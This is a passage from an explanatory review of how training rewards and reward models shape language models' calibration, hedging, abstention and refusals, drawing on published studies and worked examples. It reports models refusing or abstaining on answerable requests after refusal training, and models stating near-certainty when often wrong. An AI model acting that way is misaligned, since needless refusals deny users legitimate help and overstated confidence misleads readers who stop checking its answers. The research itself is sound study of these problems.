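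One exception was questions with missing context, where recall fell sharply during SFT, before the correctness reward was introduced. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this happened because the SFT data contained few such questions.

### Calibration after correctness training

A model can stop abstaining and still have well-calibrated confidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon compared the calibration of three Qwen3 models before training, after SFT, and after GRPO with a correctness reward. The models answered multiple-choice questions and labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, with 500 training examples for each task. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision, such as "B" or "unsafe".

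The table averages their results over the three models and lists accuracy, then ECE, both in percent. The models trained on examples from CommonsenseQA and OpenAI Moderation, but not from the other two sets.

| Test set | Before training | SFT | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0 / 22.6 | 76.3 / 7.4 | 79.8 / 18.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.3 / 12.3 | 86.9 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 7.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4 / 19.3 | 86.5 / 4.2 | 88.5 / 11.3 |
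| XSTest | 79.8 / 18.9 | 83.0 / 9.0 | 84.6 / 15.3 |

In all twelve combinations of model and test set, ECE was lower after correctness training than before training, but higher than after SFT. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over the starting model to higher accuracy rather than more sensible confidence. If a model is 100% confident in everything, its ECE equals its error rate. After correctness training, the smallest model's ECE and error rate on OpenAI Moderation were both 12.20%.

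But the models were already overconfident before this training. In 95% to nearly 100% of their sampled answers, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different option, taken from another question. The model switched to the new option 92% to 100% of the time, and usually still gave it a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning led to the option, not how likely the option is to be right. GRPO would have had almost no moderately confident outputs to reinforce even if the reward had favored them.

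The SFT models, by contrast, answered without reasoning, so any doubt had to appear in the decision token's probability. SFT also trained that probability with the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. The SFT and GRPO models differ in both their training signal and whether they reason, and we can't tell how much each difference contributed. We would learn more from SFT models that also reasoned, or from measuring confidence by how often repeated attempts agree.

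### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

Reasoning models often express doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues judged the reasoning as well as the answer, they found more expressions of uncertainty, even where the final answer was definite. Some of that doubt was indiscriminate. The s1 model's training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself, and counting its reasoning led to more false abstentions. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy but didn't improve its recall on unanswerable problems, and lowered that recall on UMWP. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

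A correctness reward makes this combination likely. Doubt in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward, and may raise it if it prompts the model to check its work. But a model that abstains because of its doubt gives up any chance of the reward. The reward also doesn't penalize a model for stating its confidence beside its answer, so a reasoning model could be good at expressing confidence and still answer everything. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though it never abstains.

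Their SimpleQA tests also show how much reasoning models differ. They ran the tests in early 2026 and didn't tell the models how errors would be scored. The figures for the last four models are calculated from the published scores, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
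| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

We don't know which rewards produced these differences, but reasoning models can abstain often, as GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 do. GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers would earn credit, it abstained on 1.5% of questions. Its right answers rose by about 6 per 100 questions and its wrong answers by 56. It had been right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but was right on only about 9% of the additional questions it answered under this instruction.

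## Training on human preference: calibration after RLHF and the dislike of hedged answers

Overlap scores penalize words that the reference lacks, and correctness rewards give nothing for an abstention. A reward model trained on human preferences has neither rule built in. If people like answers that express doubt when it is warranted, training with that reward model could teach a language model to write them.

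### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In 2023 OpenAI checked GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It treated the probability the model gave to each letter, A to D, as the model's confidence in that answer. Before post-training, these probabilities closely matched how often each letter was right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

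OpenAI attributed the change to post-training as a whole, which combined SFT, RLHF and extra rewards from classifiers that applied written rules, so RLHF may not explain all of it. The plots cover only the probabilities of letters, so they don't show whether GPT-4 hedged less in its prose. OpenAI added the extra rewards partly because RLHF could leave a model too willing to answer harmful requests and too cautious with harmless ones, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging". So preference training can also cause too much hedging.

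*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the training stages better by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and SFT both minimize a proper loss, whereas DPO does not.

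Preference training can do large damage to calibration, but much of it is reversible. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.195 for a Llama-3.1-8B model after DPO. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, reduced this to 0.113. It can't change which answer ranks first, so a good part of the problem was that the probabilities were too extreme. Further fine-tuning for calibration reduced the ECE to 0.024. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), a method that uses a pretrained model as a guide cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070. These methods correct the probabilities but don't restore hedging words such as "probably" to the model's answers.

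### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering CommonsenseQA questions. Two SFT models gave a range of ratings, while versions trained further with PPO or DPO mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale.

To test how reward models respond to stated confidence, researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better, and added a confidence score to each answer. When the two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently favored the one with high confidence, even if the answer was bad. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

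Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama-3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it fell from 0.437 to 0.257 when the model reasoned before answering, mainly because accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, average confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, including from 98.5% to 99.6% in this GSM8K comparison. So the model probably stated more confidence after PPO, but it also answered correctly more often, which usually lowered its ECE.

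The harm is clearer when the reward model scores the confidence statements themselves. In one version of the training, Leng and colleagues asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so at 0.5 the stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

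| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO, some prompts request confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

In the third row, accuracy plus ECE comes to 99.7%, so the model was claiming near-certainty about almost everything.

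The last two rows are repairs. For the first, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. For the second, they removed the confidence statement, scored the rest of the answer, and adjusted that score $\hat{r}$ using the stated confidence $s$ (from 0 to 1) and a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r}-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

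High confidence therefore adds reward to an above-average answer and subtracts it from a below-average one. Both repairs lowered ECE, but neither raised AUC meaningfully, so the models mostly became less confident overall without getting better at identifying their errors. The formula also encourages exaggeration because it is linear in $s$, so a model does best by stating full confidence whenever its expected score is above average and zero confidence whenever it is below average.

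Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that newer reward models still penalize hedges. They tested five, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, with answers that began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. All five models scored unhedged wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

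ROUGE-L ranks the two wrong answers the wrong way round too, as in the treaty example.

### What raters reward

The bias may begin with the people whose choices train reward models. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put MMLU questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers expressed confidence or doubt. When the prompt asked for this, about 65% did, and most of the models expressed confidence more often than doubt. The confident answers were right only 53% of the time, so confident wording was a poor guide to accuracy. The hedges were informative, since hedged answers were right just 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

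Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. The base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. An SFT version of GPT-3 behaved like the base model, which suggests that RLHF caused the change.

They then used an open reward model from OpenAssistant, which Fein and colleagues later included among their five, to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Applying the preference formula for reward models to the plain and hedged averages gives $\sigma(4.03+1.86)$, or 0.997, so the model in effect predicts that people would choose a plain reply over a hedged one 99.7% of the time.

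People showed a much milder dislike of hedging in the preference data used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, which suggests that people preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. Some hedged texts may have been rejected because they were vague or wrong. Capital-city questions differ from most of the training data, so the 47% and 99.7% figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a reward model can turn a slight human tendency into a strong penalty.

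Raters favor confident answers partly because they notice fewer of the mistakes in them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset more carefully. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, but especially in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

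Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality. They acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more assertive. But if raters overlook errors in assertive answers, a model can earn a higher reward by sounding more assertive without becoming more accurate.

In a separate test with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered raters' overall rating. Failing to answer a reasonable request lowered it most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Many abstentions would count as failing to answer, so a reward model that learned from such ratings would score a confident falsehood higher than "I can't answer that". The effect on a trained model is harder to predict, since BLEUBERI's two Qwen models refused more often after reward-model training than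 after BLEU training.

Readers also treat an unhedged answer as a confident one. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people saw only the opening of an AI's answer to a hard trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on answers with a plain opening nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those that began with "I'm certain". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. If training removes "I think" from a doubtful answer, many readers will stop checking it.

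### Adding hedges without changing the answer

These comparisons can't fully separate a dislike of hedges from a dislike of the answers that contain them. EMBER, a benchmark introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), separates the two by adding hedges to existing answers. GPT-4o inserted phrases that language models often use, such as "I'm not sure, but", and people checked that the results read naturally. The judges tested were language models, which many developers now use in place of human raters.

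In the first task, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and must decide whether the model's answer is right. In the second, it is given a right and a wrong response to an instruction and must pick the right one. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's right answers in the first task and picked the right response in the second. It gives both rates before and after a hedge was added to the right answer or response, with nothing else changed.

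| Judge | Accepts a right answer: plain → hedged | Picks the right response: plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

Larger judges were generally less sensitive to hedges, but GPT-4o still rejected 19 more correct answers per 100 when they were hedged, even when it was given the reference answer. It also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged, up from 82.1% to 88.6%. It seems to have treated a hedge as evidence that the answer was wrong.

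The benchmark's best-known result comes from a separate test, in which Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o with responses from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Either, both or neither could be right. The judge chose GPT-4o's response 58.6% of the time when neither response had a hedge, and 22.8% of the time when only GPT-4o's did. These figures measure the judge's preferences, not its accuracy. A hedge can therefore outweigh the difference in quality between two models, at least for this judge.

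People did much better on the first task. Groups of three judged the same 100 answers in plain or hedged form, and were 87.3% accurate on the plain answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones. This is compatible with the findings of Hosking and colleagues, whose raters had no reference answer and had to work out for themselves what was true. When people can check an answer against a reference, they may have less reason to judge it by its tone.

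The search-agent studies that replaced token F1 with a language-model judge may therefore have kept some of the penalty for hedging. A judge can accept "I think it is Canberra" as equivalent to "Canberra", but EMBER shows that judges sometimes don't. EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Do current models' hedges track their confidence?

A reward that tolerated hedges would help readers only if the hedges appeared where the model was unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, estimated a model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the other answers did not contradict the first. They compared this with how decisive the first answer sounded. On their scale, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 and a model whose tone perfectly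 matches its confidence scores 1. With an ordinary prompt, the GPT and Gemini models they tested never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges helped only a little, and the best score was 0.70.

Hedging also varies with language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o to include an expression of confidence or doubt in its answers to the same MMLU questions in five languages. About 4% of its English answers, 9% of its French answers and 59% of its Japanese answers expressed weak certainty. Its usual accuracy in these languages was 81%, 76% and 77%, so a difference in knowledge can't explain why it hedged so much more in Japanese than in French. The difference matches how speakers of those languages tend to write. Across all five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

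A model may give words like "perhaps" and "likely" its own meanings but use them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they used repeated sampling again to calculate the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge. They then checked how well these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets, so the same hedge reflected different levels of confidence on different tasks.

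Most models' expressions kept a fairly stable rank order across tasks, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as an expression. Without it, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models, whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

Putting probabilities into words is part of the difficulty. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of predicted probabilities for events such as floods. The models had to choose one phrase for how likely the event was, from a list running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another from a second list for how uncertain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase each time they saw the same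 numbers, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying summary statistics didn't fix this. A model that knows its own confidence could still choose the wrong words, though the task didn't test whether models have that knowledge.

We can't tell how much human preference training, or any other reward, contributed to these habits in commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because their developers don't disclose all the rewards they used.

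### What a learned reward can do that overlap cannot

Suppose a hedge lowers the reward for a true answer by $a$ and raises the reward for a false answer by $b$. A model that gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right gains from hedging when

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,a, \qquad \text{or } p < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the model should hedge whenever it is less than 75% confident. Under an overlap score with a single confident reference, $b$ is negative, so hedging never improves the expected score.

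In the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, $b$ was usually negative as well, but they could change it without collecting new references. They averaged each reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over unhedged ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every answer before the model scored it:

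$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

After this change, the reward models tended to favor unhedged answers on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where they had ranked the unhedged ones incorrectly. So the models already contained some information about when doubt was warranted, but the general penalty on hedges had hidden it. Their accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not fall significantly.

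These repaired reward models, however, reward hedging that matches their own uncertainty, not that of the model being trained. A reward model that is weak in chemistry may favor hedged chemistry answers even when the model being trained has good reason to state them flatly. An overlap score has the opposite problem, since the reference usually contains the right answer but the score can't use it to decide whether a hedge was warranted. A reward model that also reads the reference could in principle make that judgment, provided its training removes the tendency EMBER found in GPT-4o to treat the hedge itself as a mistake.

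## When the reference itself hedges, abstains or refuses

If overlap scores penalize doubt only because most references are confident, then using references that express doubt should remove the penalty without any change to the formula. Such references exist. Some reading-comprehension questions have a blank as the correct answer, safety datasets contain thousands of written refusals, and radiologists routinely hedge in their reports.

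### A blank as the right answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the original reading-comprehension dataset. Crowdworkers wrote them to resemble answerable questions about the same passage. The reference for each is an empty string, so exact match and token F1 are both 1 if the output is also empty and 0 if it contains an answer. "I don't know" also gets 0 unless the developers convert it to an empty string before scoring.

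Suppose a model assigns probability $u$ to the passage not containing the answer, and its best candidate has probability $a$ of being right if the passage does contain it. Under exact match, abstaining has an expected score of $u$ and answering has an expected score of $(1-u)a$, so abstaining is better when

$$u > \frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The model should abstain when $u$ exceeds 0.44 if its candidate is strong ($a = 0.8$), or 0.17 if it is weak ($a = 0.2$). If token F1 gives wrong answers 0.1 on average, the threshold for the weak candidate rises only to 0.22. So even the strictest overlap score can favor abstaining when that is sensible, provided that some references are blank.

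The mathematics experiment by Song, Shi and Zhao supports this. They accepted only "I don't know." as the answer to unanswerable problems, which amounts to exact match against a reference that abstains. This made most of their models abstain far more often.

But a blank reference in SQuAD 2.0 means that the passage lacks the answer, not that the model is unsure. If the passage contains the answer and the model can't find it, abstaining scores 0. The model gains from abstaining only because it can't be sure whether the passage contains the answer. If it answers from memory and every training question has an answer, $u$ is 0 and guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining.

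### Subtracting the overlap with false answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* from 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. Each question has several true and several false references, and "I have no comment" counts as true for every question. An output's BLEU or ROUGE score is its highest similarity to any true reference minus its highest similarity to any false one.

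One question asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. To keep the arithmetic short, take three true references ("The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system", "Nothing happens" and "I have no comment") and one false reference ("You grow watermelons in your stomach"). The ROUGE-L scores are:

| Output | True | False | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system | 1.000 | 0.143 | +0.857 |
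| I think the watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system | 0.889 | 0.125 | +0.764 |
| You grow watermelons in your stomach | 0.143 | 1.000 | −0.857 |
| I think you grow watermelons in your stomach | 0.167 | 0.857 | −0.690 |
| You do not grow watermelons in your stomach | 0.125 | 0.857 | −0.732 |
| I don't know | 0.286 | 0.000 | +0.286 |
| I have no comment | 1.000 | 0.000 | +1.000 |

Adding "I think" lowers the true answer's score by 0.093 and raises the false answer's score by 0.167. A model therefore gets a higher expected score by hedging when its confidence is below 0.167/(0.093 + 0.167), or 64%. The threshold is this high partly because "I think" happens to share the word "I" with "I have no comment". Without that match, it would be 57%.

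With one confident reference, hedging never improved the expected ROUGE-L score, because even a false answer earned a positive score from shared words, and a hedge diluted that overlap. Once overlap with a falsehood is penalized, a hedge also dilutes the penalty, so hedging raises the expected score under the same formula when the model is unsure.

The scheme would still make a poor reward. "I have no comment" scores higher than the correct answer, so a model that maximized this score would always give that reply. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by also rating whether answers are informative. "I don't know" is just as honest as "I have no comment" but scores far lower because it isn't the listed phrase.

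The true statement "You do not grow watermelons in your stomach" scores below the hedged falsehood. Here the problem is counting shared words, since a denial repeats most of the claim it denies. The developers could add the denial to the true references, but that would help only outputs with similar wording.

### Labels based on what the model knows

A reference written in advance can't record whether a particular model knows the answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the model answer the training questions first, then adds "I am sure" to the reference where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. It then trains the model on these references with SFT.

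An overlap reward could use the same references. If the reference is "Canberra. I am unsure", the output "Canberra. I am sure" has a token F1 of 0.75. The model would do best by choosing the ending it thinks more likely, so it would write "I am unsure" when it expects to be wrong more than half the time. With ordinary references, this all-or-nothing choice removes hedges that only a minority of references contain. Here it gives a reasonable result, because the hedge has only one wording and depends on the model's own errors. But as training teaches the model more answers, references based on its old mistakes would keep rewarding it for expressing doubt about answers it now knows.

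Zhai and colleagues note that earlier methods of training models to abstain improved accuracy on the questions the models answered, but lowered the share of all questions they got right.

### Scoring the reason for abstaining

A model can get full marks for answering "I don't know" without identifying what is wrong with the question, because the answer is the same string every time. To prevent this, Zhai and colleagues also scored the explanation when they trained Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On an unanswerable question, a boxed "I don't know" scores 0.3, and an explanation that matches the reference explanation adds 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores -1.

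A small language model judges whether the explanations match. Word overlap would be a bad substitute for that model. One of the paper's examples asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. If the reference explanation were "the value of y is not given", the wrong explanation "the value of x is not given" would have a ROUGE-L of 0.857, while the correct explanation "nothing in the problem defines y" would have only 0.308.

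The table gives results on Abstain-Test, about 2,900 questions that Zhai and colleagues assembled mostly from AbstentionBench. The last column is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and gave the right reason, according to OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Training | Right, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained with right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
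| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| SFT only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, explanation not scored | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both, full reward | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Both, no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

The untrained model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so its abstentions were worse than random. Reinforcement learning alone fixed that, but only 13% of the resulting abstentions on unanswerable questions came with the right reason, compared with 71% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The model seems to have learned to explain mostly by imitating reference explanations. Scoring the explanation during reinforcement learning raised the share with the right reason only slightly, from 78% to 81%.

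The penalty for needless abstention has a larger effect. Suppose a model answers half of answerable questions correctly and can always explain what an unanswerable question lacks. Without the penalty, abstaining has the higher expected reward when the model sees more than a 33% chance that the question is unanswerable. With the penalty, that threshold is 60%. If the model can't explain what is missing, it earns only 0.3 for a correct abstention, and the threshold rises to 83%. The full reward therefore encourages a model to abstain at a lower threshold when it can explain what is missing.

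When Zhai and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of training, the model abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable test questions, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose to 67.5%. Even with the full reward, the model declined a fifth of the questions it should have answered.

### References that refuse

The content of the reference matters even more for refusals, because a refusal and a helpful answer share almost no wording. If the reference is a 200-word answer, an eight-word refusal that shares three words with it has a ROUGE-L of 0.03.

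Suppose instead that a user asks for help weakening bridge cables, and the reference is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The output "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" scores 0.875. "Damaging those cables could kill people, so I won't explain how" scores 0.105, though it tells the reader more. Training on overlap with such references would therefore favor a stock apology over a refusal that gives a reason.

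Stock wording could also make a model refuse too often. As with BLEU, refusing can have the higher expected score even when most references answer, because stock refusals match each other so closely. Suppose a matching refusal scores 0.875 and a matching full answer scores 0.25. For requests that the model can't tell apart, refusing then has the higher expected score once more than 22% of the references are refusals. If the refusals were specific and varied, so that one typically scored 0.25 against another, the threshold would be 50%. Varying the refusals would reduce needless refusals, at least until the model learned to distinguish the requests.

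Evidence from refusal data comes from SFT. CoCoNot, which Brahman, Kumar and colleagues introduced in *The Art of Saying No* (2024), contains requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil. Some are harmful, and others rest on a false premise or need abilities that the model lacks. Fine-tuning an existing assistant on the reference responses made it refuse too much and damaged its general abilities. Training only a small set of added weights gave a better balance. Zhai and colleagues cite this work when they describe refusals learned through SFT as "templated and brittle", meaning that a paraphrased request may no longer trigger them. SFT alone can produce boilerplate and needless refusals, so finding them after overlap training wouldn't prove that the overlap formula caused them.

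About 12% of the Tulu 3 mixture comes from CoCoNot (about 11,000 examples) and two safety collections (another 100,000), which also contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A project that samples from Tulu 3 can therefore get many refusals or hardly any, depending on which parts it uses. BLEUBERI sampled mostly writing tasks, so its refusal counts can't show how training with an overlap reward would work on a dataset full of refusals. Comparing a model trained on CoCoNot with ROUGE-L as the reward to one trained on it with SFT would test this directly.

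### Hedges in chest X-ray reports

Radiology has many reference reports that hedge for good reason. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses Lunguage, a dataset of 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which annotators marked each finding as definite or tentative. Of the 14,049 findings, 2,066 (15%) are tentative. A language model extracted the phrases that express this doubt, and 42 occurred at least ten times, including "or" (373 times), "likely" (239), "may" (215) and "cannot be excluded" (71).

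Rabaey and colleagues ranked the 42 phrases by certainty. They showed four language models pairs of sentences from the reports, asked which one made the finding sound more certain, and used a rating system for competitive games to turn the results into a ranking. Six doctors then judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average. Two hedges can therefore differ in meaning, and doctors don't always agree on which is stronger.

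This variety makes it hard to earn overlap by hedging. Adding a word to an answer raises its expected ROUGE-L only if the word's chance of matching exceeds half the current score. For a report scoring 0.26, which is typical of a good model, the threshold is 13%. "Likely" accompanies only 12% of Lunguage's tentative findings, so adding it would fall just short even if the model knew that the radiologist had hedged. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a different list of hedges, without "or", on 276,778 reports, and "likely" made up 22% of the hedges it found. At that rate, adding "likely" would improve the score only if the model were about 60% sure that the radiologist had hedged. Only 15% of findings are tentative, so the model is unlikely to be that sure about many findings.

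Two projects have trained report-writing models on overlap. DeepMedix-R1 (Zhu, Pu and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*) has the reward that is closer to purely lexical. For open-ended answers, its answer score is the average of BLEU-1, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, multiplied by 1.5, and smaller terms reward the format and references to regions of the image. After SFT and then GRPO, the model's average over word-overlap and factual metrics rose from 0.241 to 0.293. Four specialists compared its reasoning with a general model's on relevance, correctness, completeness and two kinds of preference. None of these ratings measured whether the model was suitably uncertain.

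Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) ran the better-controlled comparison in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*. They further trained one 8-billion-parameter model, RadVLM, with GRPO on four different rewards. GLEU, a relative of BLEU for single sentences, takes the lower of n-gram precision and recall. RadGraph-F1 uses a program to extract findings, body parts and the relations between them from the generated and reference reports, then compares the two sets. RadCliQ combines several scores, including RadGraph-F1 and BERTScore. In the table, GREEN is a language model's rating of how well the findings match the reference.

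| Reward | ROUGE-L | GREEN | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 26.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 33.7 | 209 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | 33.1 | 206 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 32.7 | 171 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 93 |

GLEU improved every quality measure that Gundersen and colleagues used, so an overlap reward can work well in this field. But they didn't count hedges, although one of their tools, CheXbert, can label a finding as uncertain. Applying it to the saved outputs would show whether GLEU had reduced the number of uncertain findings. The model trained on RadGraph-F1 probably lost many hedges along with other content, since its reports shrank to about 15 words.

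### Rewarding the right degree of certainty

A reward could also credit uncertainty however it is worded. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*. A program extracts the medical terms from each report and labels every observation as definitely present, definitely absent or uncertain. The reward is an F1 score over these labeled terms, so "possible effusion" and "effusion cannot be excluded" can both match an effusion labeled uncertain in the reference. In the version that worked best, the program also checks whether each term is linked to another.

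They trained a small model to imitate the reports, then trained it further on an equal mix of this reward and BERTScore, with a small weight on the original imitation objective. The table gives precision, then recall, for each label.

| Label | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely present | 26.6% / 15.7% | 33.6% / 29.8% |
| Definitely absent | 29.8% / 48.4% | 49.5% / 47.3% |
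| Uncertain | 13.5% / 3.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The model stopped producing correct uncertain findings altogether, even though the references contained them and the reward didn't depend on the exact hedge. Of the words that the references marked as uncertain, it wrote 30% as definite and left out the rest.

The half-the-score threshold for adding a word also applies to these terms and may explain this pattern. The model's reward began at 0.20, so the threshold was about 10%, and uncertain terms matched 13.5% of the time. By the end, the reward had reached 0.35 and the threshold was about 17%. Terms labeled present or absent matched well above that rate, but uncertain terms no longer did. This estimate is rough because it ignores BERTScore and the check for links, but it implies that including a rare and hard-to-predict label can start to lower the reward as the rest of the report improves.

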